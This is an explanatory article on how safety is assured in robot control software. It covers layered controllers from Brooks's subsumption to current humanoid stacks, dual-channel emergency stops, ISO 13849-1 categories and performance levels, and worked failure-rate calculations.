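# How safety is assured in complex robot control software: layered controllers, runtime monitors and redundancy

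## What does robot control software do, and what does it mean to make it safe?

Robot control software turns sensor readings into motor commands. Assuring its safety means reducing the risk of injury from those commands to a level that society accepts, and producing evidence that the risk is that low. This has become harder because many robots now work outside the fenced cells where factory machines traditionally stood, and their software often includes parts that engineers train on data instead of writing by hand. Nobody can show that such software is correct as a whole, so engineers surround it with smaller mechanisms that they can check.

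Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes the standards that robot makers design to. *Robotics* (2025), ISO's draft of a new edition of its robot vocabulary, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. The definition includes the control system, which is all the hardware and software that monitor and control the robot's behaviour and its interaction with nearby people and objects.

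Suppose a robot carries open boxes between workbenches in a factory. It has an arm with a gripper mounted on a wheeled base, a combination that ISO calls a mobile manipulator. No fence separates it from the workers, and a box that tilts too far spills its contents. In the doctoral thesis *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, Masson (2019) studied a similar KUKA manufacturing robot under two conditions: the arm must not be extended while the base moves faster than a set speed, and a gripped box must not tilt beyond a set angle.

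### One control cycle

Suppose the robot is rolling down an aisle with a box of bolts when a worker steps out from behind a rack.

The cycle begins with sensing. Internal sensors measure the robot itself. Encoders measure the angles of its joints and wheels, and an inertial sensor measures its acceleration and rotation. External sensors measure the robot's surroundings. For example, a laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in the aisle, including the worker's legs.

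State estimation then combines the readings to work out where the robot, the box and the worker are and how fast each is moving. Vasic and Billard note in *Safety Issues in Human-Robot Interactions* that every sensor reading contains noise, so robots usually merge several sensors with filters that account for the uncertainty of each. The result may be a probability distribution over possible positions, or the set of all positions that the readings have not ruled out. A worker still half hidden by the rack could be anywhere in a fairly large patch of floor.

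Planning determines what the robot does next. For the box carrier, this means choosing a workbench, a route for the base around the worker, and a trajectory for the arm, which is a path with a time set for each point. Motion control compares the planned movement with the measured one and computes corrections, such as a new speed for each wheel and a new target for each joint. Finally, the motor drives, which are power electronics, send current through the motors to produce the force that the motion controller specifies.

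These stages do not run in lockstep. Typical rates, which vary several-fold between makes, look like this:

| Stage | What it produces for the box carrier | Typical update rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Distances in the aisle; joint and wheel angles | 10–40 Hz for laser scanners and cameras; about 1,000 Hz for encoders |
| State estimation | Position and speed of base, arm and worker | 20–200 Hz |
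| Planning | Route around the worker; arm trajectory | 1–20 Hz; choice of the next box only when needed |
| Motion control | Target for each wheel and joint | 100–1,000 Hz |
| Motor drives | Current in each motor | 10,000–20,000 Hz |

The base keeps moving between software updates. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 15 centimetres between updates of a planner that runs at 10 Hz, and 1.5 millimetres between updates of a motion controller that runs at 1,000 Hz. Any part of the software that has to react to the worker's legs should therefore not wait for the planner.

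Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping autonomous systems out of danger, put the cycle into two equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)  and  yₖ = h(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

Here x is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step k, u is the command the software chooses, and y is what the sensors measure. The disturbance d covers everything the model does not predict, such as motor wear, sensor noise or a worker's movements. The software controls u but not d, and it has to rely on y because it cannot observe x directly. Hsu and colleagues caution that the equations describe separate instants while a robot moves continuously, so a designer must also make sure that nothing goes wrong between steps.

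### Industrial, service and dynamically stable robots

The box carrier does the work of an industrial robot. ISO uses that term for automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulators with three or more axes that do automation work in an industrial environment. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), safety standard 10218-1, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults. A service robot performs useful tasks for people or equipment, such as cleaning floors or guiding visitors, and the public can often walk up to it.

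This difference matters more for safety than any difference in the machinery. A factory can train its workers and paint lines on its floor, but a shopping centre cannot train its visitors, some of whom are toddlers. The same arm on the same base would need different protection in a hospital corridor than between workbenches.

The standards do not fit the box carrier neatly, either. ISO 10218-1 covers the arm but not the hazards that arise from mobility when the arm is mounted on a mobile platform. ISO's separate standard for industrial mobile robots is still a working draft.

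"Dynamically stable" describes how a robot stays upright, whether in a factory or outside one. ISO's *Robotics*, a committee draft numbered 25785-1, applies the term to industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power, such as two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing machines. According to the proposal for this standard that BSI, the British standards body, put online, none of the existing standards for industrial robots, driverless trucks or service robots dealt with balancing machines in industry. A humanoid may fall on somebody if its power is cut, whereas the box carrier's brakes hold it where it stands.

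### Hazard, risk, fault and failure

Most basic safety terms have more exact meanings than they do in everyday speech. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general standard for machines, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The moving arm is a hazard because it could crush a hand, and so is the box of bolts, because it could land on a foot. A hazard can't injure anyone when nobody is near it, so ISO uses a separate term, hazardous situation, for when a person is exposed to a hazard.

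Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A gripper that drops a box of foam pads every week may present less risk than one that drops a box of steel castings every ten years. Since all products retain some risk, ISO's draft asks for a tolerable level, based on the current values of society and, at a minimum, the law. Setting that level therefore takes judgement as well as calculation. The draft also warns designers not to presume that risk is low because there have been few or no accidents. This applies to new robots, which have clean records mainly because they have not been in use for long.

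A failure is the event of losing the ability to perform as required, while a fault is the condition of being unable to perform as required because of something internal. When a cable to a wheel encoder snaps, that is a failure, and from then on the robot has a fault. Software does not wear out, but it can still have faults, because ISO's definition includes those that stem from a deficiency in specification, design or manufacture. If a programmer leaves a check out of the braking routine, the fault exists from that day, but it may have no effect for years, until a situation arises that needs the check.

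ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk. Stopping the base when the scanner detects legs in front of it is a safety function, but choosing the right workbench is not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive, defines it as a function that carries out a protective measure to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Engineers grade the reliability of each safety function on a scale of performance levels from a to e.

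A safety function is usually meant to bring the robot to a safe state, in which it poses no unacceptable risk. For the box carrier this will mostly mean standing still while keeping hold of the box. The EU regulation requires that no piece held by a machine fall or be ejected, even when the power supply fails, so a gripper that opens when it loses power would be a poor design for a robot holding a box of bolts at head height.

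A protective stop halts the robot's motion as a safeguard and keeps the program's place so that the robot can resume later. When the worker steps out, a safeguard triggers the stop automatically, and after the worker has passed, the robot can continue to the same workbench with the same box. A person starts an emergency stop with a single action, typically pressing a red button.

### Why safe and reliable are different things

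ISO defines reliability as the ability to perform a required function without failing, under specified conditions and for a given period, and this definition does not mention people.

A robot can therefore be safe but useless. Hsu and colleagues give the extreme case of a robot in a static environment that avoids every collision by never moving. In milder cases from practice, early prototypes of self-driving cars sometimes abandoned merges into busy motorway traffic and took the off-ramp. Engineers use the term permissiveness for the degree to which a protective mechanism still lets the robot do its job.

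The opposite case, in which a robot works exactly as its programmers intended and still injures someone, worries safety engineers more. ISO's definition of a hazard includes dangers that are permanently present during intended use, such as the motion of hazardous parts. A worker can put a hand in the path of a robot arm when every component is working. Masson recounts that in 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre drove into a toddler who had fallen over and whom it could not detect. Nothing in that account suggests that a part had broken. A robot can meet all its requirements and still hit a child if those requirements don't cover children lying on the floor.

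A robot that has not touched anybody yet may still be unsafe. Hsu and colleagues define the safe set as the region of states from which the robot can ensure safety at all future times. This region is smaller than the region of states where nothing bad is happening now. Suppose the box carrier travels at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and takes a tenth of a second to react. It rolls 0.15 metres before braking begins and another 1.5² / (2 × 1) ≈ 1.13 metres before it stops, about 1.3 metres in all. A worker standing one metre ahead is still unhurt, but the robot will hit the worker unless it can steer around them or they jump aside.

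Reliability does affect safety, but only through the safety functions. Vasic and Billard list loose connections, faulty electronics and programming bugs among the causes of robot accidents, and note that even the most attentive operator cannot foresee the results, such as an arm that reaches an uncontrolled speed or fails to stop. A worn-out gripper motor disrupts production, but if the circuit that stops the base wears out, the next person in the aisle is in danger.

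### Why engineers confine trust to small parts

Programmers remove as many faults from the program as they can, but Masson assumes that no complex system can be considered free of faults, least of all an autonomous one.

Robot control software is hard to check partly because of its size. Model checking searches every state that a model of the program can reach to determine whether a given property always holds. Forty on/off variables already allow about a trillion combinations, and a robot's software has far more variables than that, many of them with more than two possible values. A model simple enough to search may leave out details that matter. Concurrency adds to the difficulty because many parts of the software run at the same time, and the steps of two ten-step tasks can interleave in 184,756 different orders. A bug may appear in only one of those orders, so a test that passes today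 can fail tomorrow on the same inputs. Testers can also stage only a limited number of situations in the time they have.

People are a harder problem because they are not part of the program. They move unpredictably, as Vasic and Billard stress, and no model of the environment is complete. Masson describes a project that used model checking to verify all the possible decisions of an autonomous system. The proof showed that the system would never choose to move towards an unsafe situation, but such a situation could still arise, for instance through an unexpected change in the surroundings.

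Learned components add a different difficulty. The behaviour of a controller trained on examples is determined by a large set of numbers, so a reviewer has no line of code to compare with a requirement. Hsu and colleagues note that data-driven methods tend to lack well-understood guarantees and can fail catastrophically without warning.

The program's size looks like the least permanent of these obstacles, because proof tools keep improving. But the worker in the aisle will remain unpredictable, so even a proof about the whole program would rest on assumptions about what people do and what the sensors detect. Those assumptions would have to be checked while the robot is running.

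Small parts of the software can sometimes be proved correct. Masson cites a team that used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that an algorithm for avoiding static obstacles was correct. The team also obtained a safety certification for the method and its implementation. The proof was possible because the algorithm did one narrow thing. European law allows for the same strategy. The EU regulation requires that faults in a control system's hardware or logic not lead to hazardous situations, not that the system be free of faults. For machines whose behaviour evolves by itself, it also requires that the control system not cause actions beyond a defined task and movement space. A manufacturer can try to meet these requirements by building a boundary around the complicated part and proving properties of the boundary.

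Engineers build that boundary with three kinds of mechanism, each against a different threat.

Layered control divides the software into levels that run at the same time, so a simple collision-avoiding level close to the motors keeps working whatever the planner proposes. This guards against unsuitable behaviour, such as following a route planned for an empty aisle after the worker has stepped into it.

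Redundancy gives a safety function more than one channel, where each channel is a complete path from sensor through logic to actuator. This protects against broken parts, so if a wire in one channel snaps, another channel can still stop the base.

A runtime monitor watches the robot while it works and intervenes when a safety condition is about to fail, for example by braking the base when its speed nears the limit for an extended arm. It guards against wrong commands without determining whether a bug, a bad sensor reading or a badly trained network produced them.

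## How do layered controllers divide the work, and which layer prevents a collision?

Running a simple collision-avoiding level underneath the planner began with mobile robots in the 1980s. Until then, most builders arranged their software as a chain in which sensors fed a map, the map fed a planner and the planner fed the motors. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that every link has to exist before the robot can run, and that a change to one link can spread to its neighbours. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks proposed dividing the software by what the robot does.

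### Subsumption and the robot Allen

Brooks listed eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders about without hitting anything, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. At level 7 it reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. Programmers first build a complete control system, from sensors to motors, that achieves level 0. They debug it thoroughly and then never alter it. Next they add a layer that can read data from the existing one and insert data into it, and the two together achieve level 1. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

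Each layer consists of modules, small programs that run independently and exchange messages over connections that Brooks called wires. A higher layer intervenes through an extra wire connected to a module in a lower layer. If the wire connects to the module's input, a message on it suppresses the normal input and takes its place. If the wire connects to the module's output, a message on it inhibits the module, so anything the module sends is lost and not replaced. Both effects wear off after a set time.

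Brooks tried this on Allen, a cylindrical robot about 43 centimetres wide with a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing the echo of a sound. In level 0, the Sonar module turned the readings into a map of the obstacles around the robot. The Collide module checked the map for anything dead ahead and, if it found something, sent a halt message to the module that drove the robot forward. The Feelforce module used the same map, treated each obstacle as if it were pushing the robot away with a force proportional to 1/r², where r is its distance, and added the pushes together. A person half a metre away counted sixteen times as much as a person two metres away. When the total was large enough, the Runaway module turned the robot and drove it in the direction of the push. With only this layer running, Allen sat in an open space until somebody approached, and two people could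 herd it through a doorway.

Level 1 added a Wander module, which picked a new heading about every ten seconds, and an Avoid module, which combined that heading with the same level 0 force that Runaway used. Avoid's output suppressed Runaway's, so the new layer overrode one of the two protective reactions, but it left the halt wire alone. Brooks (1990) notes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, a later account of the same robot, that the halt reflex kept working unchanged beneath the new layers.

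Allen ran for a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything. That is weak evidence by factory standards. Brooks conceded that the moving obstacles had deliberately moved slowly, and that a fast object or a cluttered room might still cause a collision. The halt reflex also covered only forward motion. This hardly matters for a round robot turning on the spot, but the box carrier's arm would swing across the aisle during a turn, so the carrier would need a halt for turning as well.

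### Feedback control, sequencing and deliberation

Subsumption worked well for moving around without collisions and less well for longer tasks. Its most ambitious early robot, Herbert, was built to fetch drink cans in an office. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, found no record of Herbert ever completing the task flawlessly. Gat also cites Hartley and Pipitone, who tried the architecture in 1991. They found that because upper layers interfere with the internals of lower ones, a small change at the bottom could force a redesign of the whole controller. They added that the low level should sometimes override the high one, whereas in Brooks's scheme the high level overrides the low.

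The design that replaced it keeps a planner but adds a layer between the planner and the motion control. In *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains*, Firby (1987) proposed the reactive action package, a unit of software that pursues one goal, monitors the result and replans if necessary. By the early 1990s several groups had independently built robots with three layers, which Gat calls the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. On the box carrier, the deliberator would work out the order of deliveries and the route. The sequencer would choose a suitable behaviour, such as following the aisle or docking at a bench, and switch to another if that one failed. The controller would control the robot's motion for that behaviour in a fast feedback loop.

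In *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997) describe a three-layer controller in which the bottom layer has a cycle time of milliseconds, the sequencer tenths of a second, and the planner seconds to tens of seconds. The speeds differ because a feedback loop stays stable only if each pass finishes within a short, fixed time, whereas a planner searches through possible futures, and the length of the search depends on the problem. Bonasso and colleagues concluded that obstacle avoidance belongs in the bottom layer because it has to run in a tight loop, and that path planning does not belong there because it would slow down every other behaviour that waited for its answer.

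Another reason for the split, according to Gat, is that stored information goes out of date. The controller stores almost none, the sequencer keeps a record of what has happened, and the deliberator works with predictions, which can be wrong by the time the robot acts on them. Gat describes researchers chasing a robot to press its emergency stop because one step of its plan had turned out unexpectedly and it was carrying out the next step in the wrong place.

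### The stack on a current robot

Robots that use learned models still divide control by speed, but neural networks now fill most of the layers. At the top, a vision-language model interprets the instruction and the scene from text and images. A faster learned policy turns that interpretation into movements, and a whole-body controller or a set of joint controllers carries them out. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a vision-language layer over a learned whole-body controller is one of the standard arrangements for humanoids.

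*Introducing Helix 02*, published in January 2026 by the humanoid maker Figure, describes three such networks. System 2 interprets scenes and language, System 1 converts data from all the robot's sensors into joint targets, and System 0 keeps the body balanced while tracking those targets. Figure gives no rate for System 2, but *Leap-VLA* (2026) puts the large model in the original Helix at 7–9 Hz. *HANDOFF* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *WB-WAM* (2026) both used the Unitree G1, a small humanoid, and reported the rate of every stage.

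| Layer | Figure | Yang and colleagues | *WB-WAM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or planning | 7–9 Hz in the original Helix | 0.001 Hz to split up the instruction; 0.1 Hz for the vision-language model | About 1 Hz |
| Movement commands | 200 Hz | 1–50 Hz | 20 Hz |
| Whole-body control | 1,000 Hz | 50 Hz | 50 Hz |
| Joint commands | 1,000 Hz | 500 Hz | 500 Hz |

Below these layers, the motor drives enforce their own limits, such as a maximum current. These limits cap the force of a movement but do not change when somebody is in the way.

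A policy can issue commands much more often than it uses new camera images. Many policies compute a batch of movements from one image and finish most or all of the batch before taking another. The policy in *Language-Forcing* (2026) sends 50 commands a second but requests a new batch only every 0.4 seconds, and computing the batch takes another 91 milliseconds on average. In *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device model to humanoids, a batch lasts 1.6 seconds. Live Science's *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast* reports that VLASH, a method that starts computing the next batch while the robot is still executing the current one, cut the longest reaction time by a factor of up to 11.8. VLASH predicts where the robot will be when that batch starts, but not where nearby people will be.

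The fastest layers of these humanoids also cannot detect a bystander. System 0 receives only joint states and base motion, and the controller of Yang and colleagues receives ten command numbers and measurements of the robot's own body. Allen's bottom layer used sonar to avoid people, but a humanoid's bottom layer keeps the robot upright, and collision avoidance has moved to a higher layer. *SWAP* (2026), a method for steering a humanoid around obstacles, puts collision avoidance in a slower planner and stability in a fast controller, because a single network has trouble learning two competing objectives. This division may be sensible for balance, but it goes against the rule that Bonasso and colleagues drew from their robots.

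Wheeled robots, which don't need a balancing layer, can also lack a fast collision layer. The robots in *π0.5* (2025) have two arms on a wheeled base, much like the box carrier. The model sends targets for the arms and base at 50 Hz, and simple controllers move each joint towards its target, with no collision detection in between. A manufacturer can add a separate guard between such a model and the joints, but the stack does not include one.

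### A worker steps into the planned path

Suppose the box carrier's planner has just computed a correct path down an empty aisle. The robot is following it at 1.5 metres per second when a worker steps out two metres ahead.

If a halt reflex like Allen's runs in the control layer, with its own feed from the laser scanner, it can trigger within about a tenth of a second. The robot needs about 1.3 metres to stop, as calculated earlier, so it stops about 70 centimetres short of the worker. The planner is not involved in the stop. At its next update, it finds the aisle blocked and looks for another route.

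Suppose there is no such reflex and a learned policy drives the base, with the timings of the humanoid policies above. If the worker appears just after the policy has taken an image, a policy with batches of 1.6 seconds takes its next image too late. The robot covers the two metres in 1.33 seconds and hits the worker at full speed. With batches of 0.4 seconds and 91 milliseconds of computing, the robot stops about 14 centimetres short of the worker, provided the policy has learned to brake for people.

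The reflex can also fail to prevent the collision if another behaviour suppresses it. In a narrow aisle the racks on either side might keep triggering the reflex, and to avoid needless stops a programmer might let the path-following behaviour suppress the halt message, much as Avoid suppressed Runaway on Allen. When the worker steps out, the scanner detects the worker's legs and the reflex sends its message, but the brakes never receive it, so the robot depends on the next plan to stop. If the planner updates once a second, the robot may travel 1.5 metres before it starts to brake, and it hits the worker at about 1.1 metres per second even though every module has done what its programmer intended.

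A time limit on suppression protects against a planner that stops sending commands, but not against one that keeps sending out-of-date commands. On most of Brooks's later robots, a suppressing message held for two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If the box carrier's planner crashed, the reflex would be back within 0.08 seconds, or 12 centimetres of travel. In the aisle, however, the planner is still sending commands, so the reflex stays suppressed.

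The layer that prevents a collision with a worker must detect the worker, react quickly and stop the robot without being overruled by another layer. Gat's robot Alfred, which competed in a 1993 contest, came close to this. Its controller contained a short safety routine that always ran, whichever behaviour the sequencer had chosen. The routine stopped the robot for an obstacle close in front, slowed it for one further off, and let it speed up again only gradually as the readings stayed clear. Later designs such as safety filters and the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted fallback controller can take over from the main controller, also let the simpler part override the rest.

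### Layers of competence and layers of protection

Each of Brooks's layers of competence adds an ability and builds on the layers beneath it. Engineers also use "layer" in a largely unrelated sense. In chemical plants, an independent layer of protection is a safeguard that can prevent an accident by itself when everything else has failed, such as a relief valve on a tank whose pressure controller has stuck.

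Without level 0, Allen's level 1 has no obstacle forces to add to its heading and no halt reflex, so the robot wanders into the furniture. Brooks acknowledges that level 1 relies to a large degree on level 0. By contrast, if somebody removes one of two independent protection layers, the other still stops the robot. A higher layer of competence may also overrule a lower one, whereas a protection layer usually overrules the layers that carry out the task.

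The confusion can make a robot look better protected than it is. Figure writes that System 0 ensures that every motion is executed "smoothly, safely, and stably", which is a reasonable description of keeping a humanoid on its feet. But System 0 has no data about the surroundings, so a risk assessment would be wrong to count it as a layer of protection for a person standing next to the robot.

Counting protection layers also requires checking that they fail independently. Suppose the planner fails to avoid a person once in 100 encounters, and a separate braking function fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both occur together once in 100,000 encounters. If both functions use the same scanner, and it misses a person once in 2,000 encounters, they fail together at least that often, which is 50 times the independent rate.

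### How layers that work separately fail together

Some failures come from the way layers combine. Allen's higher level sometimes chose a goal on the far side of a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then cancelled out, and the robot stood still until another module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new goal. That was harmless, but a similar combination in Alfred's safety routine could have hurt someone. After hitting something in front, Alfred backed up for a few seconds to relieve the strain on its motors, but its obstacle detection did not use the five rear-facing sonars. Backing away from a collision and looking ahead are each sensible for a robot that mostly drives forward, but together they meant that Alfred could back into a person standing behind it.

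The robot also doesn't always move as its upper layers request. On Allen, the obstacle forces changed every heading that the exploring layer requested, so that layer had to measure the robot's actual movement and send corrections. The problem is harder for a planner like the one in SWAP, which specifies an obstacle-free path for the base and upper body and leaves the balance controller to work out the full motion of the joints. If the controller departs from the path to keep the robot upright, an elbow can pass through space that the planner never checked.

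Level 1 inserts data into level 0's internal connections, which weakens Brooks's promise that programmers can debug level 0 once and leave it alone. Level 0's code stays the same, but tests of level 0 by itself no longer cover all the conditions in which it runs, so someone has to retest the combination each time a layer is added.

Layers can also stop together because they run on the same computer. Most of Allen's processing, including level 0, took place on a single workstation that communicated with the robot over a slow radio link. A crash of that machine would have stopped both the halt reflex and the exploring. In the system of Bonasso and colleagues, one slow image-processing routine could delay obstacle avoidance even without a crash, because the software could not interrupt a behaviour in progress. A programmer could request that a behaviour run at a certain frequency, but the software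 could not enforce the request. Bonasso and colleagues reported that none of their tasks had needed guaranteed timing, but they expected that harder tasks would.

Layers share sensors more often than any other component. Collide, Runaway and Avoid all depended on the one map that Allen's Sonar module produced. A smooth wall at an angle can reflect the sound away, so that no echo returns and the sonar misses the wall. Any obstacle missing from the map was missing for all three modules. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. The box carrier has the same problem if a single scanner at shin height supplies both its planner and its halt reflex, because neither will react to a worker leaning into the aisle from behind a rack. Alfred could detect obstacles without sonar by monitoring the current in its motors, which rose when the robot pushed against something, but this worked only after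 it had hit the obstacle.

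## How does redundancy keep a safety function working when a part fails?

A halt reflex that depends on one scanner, one computer and one brake circuit fails if any one of them breaks. A second channel guards against that and is easy to add. It is harder to detect that one channel has failed while the other still works, and to prevent a single event from disabling both.

### An emergency stop through two channels

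When a worker presses the box carrier's red button, the button's stem forces open two separate electrical contacts. Until then, a small current flows through each contact to its own processor. When its current stops, each processor opens its own contactor, a heavy switch in the line that feeds the motors. The contactors are wired in series, so if either one opens, the motors lose power and brakes that need current to stay open clamp shut. On a rolling base, the processors usually let the drives slow the wheels for a moment before they cut the power.

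Both channels treat a missing current as a request to stop, so a snapped wire or a dead power supply halts the robot.

A protective stop uses the same signal path, but a laser scanner triggers it instead of the button. The scanner has two outputs but often only one laser and one window, so a scanner built for safety keeps checking its own beam and window and switches both outputs off if dust blocks the light.

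Suppose that years of switching have welded contactor A shut. The next time someone presses the button, only contactor B opens. The robot stops as usual, so nobody standing beside it can tell that only one channel still works. If contactor B also welds shut a year later, pressing the button will not stop the robot.

Cross-checking reveals the weld while contactor B still works. Each contactor has a small extra contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that shows whether the contactor opened. After the stop, the processors detect that contactor A is still closed and keep the robot from restarting until someone repairs the contactor. They also compare the button's two signals. If one channel shows that the button is pressed and the other doesn't do so within half a second, a contact or a wire has failed, and the processors stop the robot.

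The check on a contactor works only when the contactor has to open. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) note in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, that a relay's failure to open typically shows up only when something triggers the safety function. A weld can therefore stay hidden for three years if nobody presses the button in that time. For this reason, test bodies in the machinery sector ask for such switches to be tested at least once a year, or at least once a month where the circuit must reach the highest performance level.

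### Categories and performance levels

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts circuits into five categories by what happens to the safety function when a part fails. A circuit's category limits the performance level it can reach.

| Category | Structure | Effect of a fault | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel of suitable parts | Can disable the function | b |
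| 1 | One channel of well-tried parts | Can disable the function, but is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel plus test equipment | Can disable the function until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels | A single fault does not disable the function; some faults stay hidden | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels with thorough checks | Neither a single fault nor a build-up of hidden faults disables the function | e |

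According to Hauke and colleagues, complex electronics such as microprocessors do not generally count as well-tried parts, so a robot's main computer could not serve as a category 1 channel. They add that running two programs on one computer does not normally make two channels, because one hardware failure can stop both.

In category 2, the tests have to run at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, unless the test runs at the moment the function is needed and stops the machine in time. If workers step in front of the box carrier 50 times an hour, the tests have to run more than once per second.

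The categories apply to parts of a safety function as well as to the whole. Designers now assign a category to each subsystem, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the German accident insurers' summary of the standard's latest revision. The box carrier could combine a category 3 scanner with category 4 logic.

The performance level also depends on the mean time to dangerous failure, the average time until a channel fails in a way that defeats the safety function. A contactor that fails to open is dangerous, for example, while one that fails to close is only a nuisance. Designers calculate a channel's mean time by adding up the failure rates of its parts and taking the reciprocal. With a scanner at 50 years, a processor at 100 and a contactor at 200, the channel comes to 1 / (1/50 + 1/100 + 1/200), or about 29 years. This is an average, so roughly one such channel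 in 30 would fail dangerously within its first year. ISO 13849-1 classes 3 to 10 years as low, 10 to 30 as medium and 30 to 100 as high. It counts times above 100 years only in category 4, so that good components can't make up for a weak structure.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic checks find. It is rated as none below 60%, low from 60% to under 90%, medium from 90% to under 99%, and high at 99% or more.

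Designers estimate the hourly rate of dangerous failures of the safety function from the category, the mean time to dangerous failure, the diagnostic coverage and the measures against common cause failures. Hauke and colleagues give the bands below. The last column converts the upper limit of each band into years of round-the-clock operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
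|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 years |

A thousand robots working day and night at the upper limit of PL d would have about nine dangerous failures a year. Such a failure injures someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone discovers the fault. The PL bands cover only random hardware failures. ISO 13849-1 instead sets requirements for how developers specify, write and test software, because a programming mistake has no wear-out rate to include in the calculation.

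### A worked calculation

Suppose each channel of the box carrier's stop fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and the automatic checks find 90% of those failures. That leaves one undetected dangerous failure per million hours in each channel, a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour. A technician tests both channels thoroughly once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours. Assume also that 2% of each channel's failures, a fraction called β, have a common cause that disables the other channel at the same moment.

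Failures with separate causes are dangerous only if the second channel fails before a test has revealed the first failure. On average, half a year has passed since the last test, so the chance that a particular channel has already failed unnoticed is about λT/2. The other channel fails at the rate λ, and either channel can be the one that goes first. The rate for the pair is therefore 2 × λ × λT/2 = λ²T. Only the 98% of failures with separate causes belong in this term, and the common cause failures add βλ:

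((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ = (0.98² × 10⁻¹² × 8,760) + (0.02 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is about 35 times better than a single channel. Separate failures contribute 0.84 × 10⁻⁸, and common causes contribute 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, or 70% of the total. The same formula, extended to three channels for one row, gives the effect of various changes.

| Arrangement | Separate causes (10⁻⁸ per hour) | Common causes (10⁻⁸ per hour) | Total (10⁻⁸ per hour) |
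|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, yearly test, β = 2% | 0.84 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Test every five years | 4.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Test every month | 0.07 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Third identical channel that can also stop the robot | 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| β = 1% | 0.86 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| β = 10% | 0.71 | 10 | 10.7 |

Adding a third identical channel helps about as much as testing monthly, and halving the common causes helps slightly more than either. Hauke and colleagues warn that the benefits of redundancy almost vanish at a β of 10% or more. At 10%, the pair in this example would still be nine times better than a single channel, but it would no longer fall within the band for PL e.

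The original pair is within that band, but the number alone does not qualify it for PL e. If the channels end in contactors, PL e also requires a monthly test, so with a yearly test this circuit could reach only PL d.

The benefit of the second channel therefore depends on β, which designers can rarely measure. ISO 13849-1 instead uses a checklist of eight precautions worth 100 points in total. They include protection against dirt or electromagnetic interference (25 points), different technologies or designs in the two channels (20), and physical separation of their signal paths (15). A circuit passes with 65 points, which the developers of the method equated with a β of 2%. On the box carrier, separation would mean running the button's two circuits through separate cables along the arm. If they shared a cable, a single pinch could short-circuit both and keep the currents flowing after someone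 has pressed the button.

The checklist is crude because a designer receives all the points for a precaution or none, and a circuit with 65 points gets the same 2% as one with 100. Two identical channels can score 80 without any diversity. Adding more channels does not solve the problem either. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration had damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system.

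### Stopping safely or carrying on

In the box carrier's circuit, the motors receive power only when both channels agree, and any disagreement stops the robot. This is two-out-of-two voting. Engineers in process plants would call the same circuit one-out-of-two because they count the channels that must demand a shutdown.

Two-out-of-two voting increases false alarms. If each channel wrongly demands a stop once in 10,000 hours, the pair stops the robot needlessly once in 5,000 hours, or about every seven months of continuous work. Two-out-of-three voting avoids most of these stops. Three channels report to a voter, which follows the majority, so the robot keeps working whether one channel wrongly demands a stop or fails to demand one when it should. After that failure, the two remaining channels can work as a pair that stops the robot if they disagree.

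With the numbers above, however, the voting trio has a higher rate of dangerous failure than the pair. Hidden failures in any two of the three channels outvote the healthy one, and this can happen in three ways. The rate from separate failures therefore triples to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the total rises from 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Three channels can be safer than two only if any one of them can stop the robot, but false stops then become more frequent. The voter also needs protection, because a single faulty voter can defeat all three channels.

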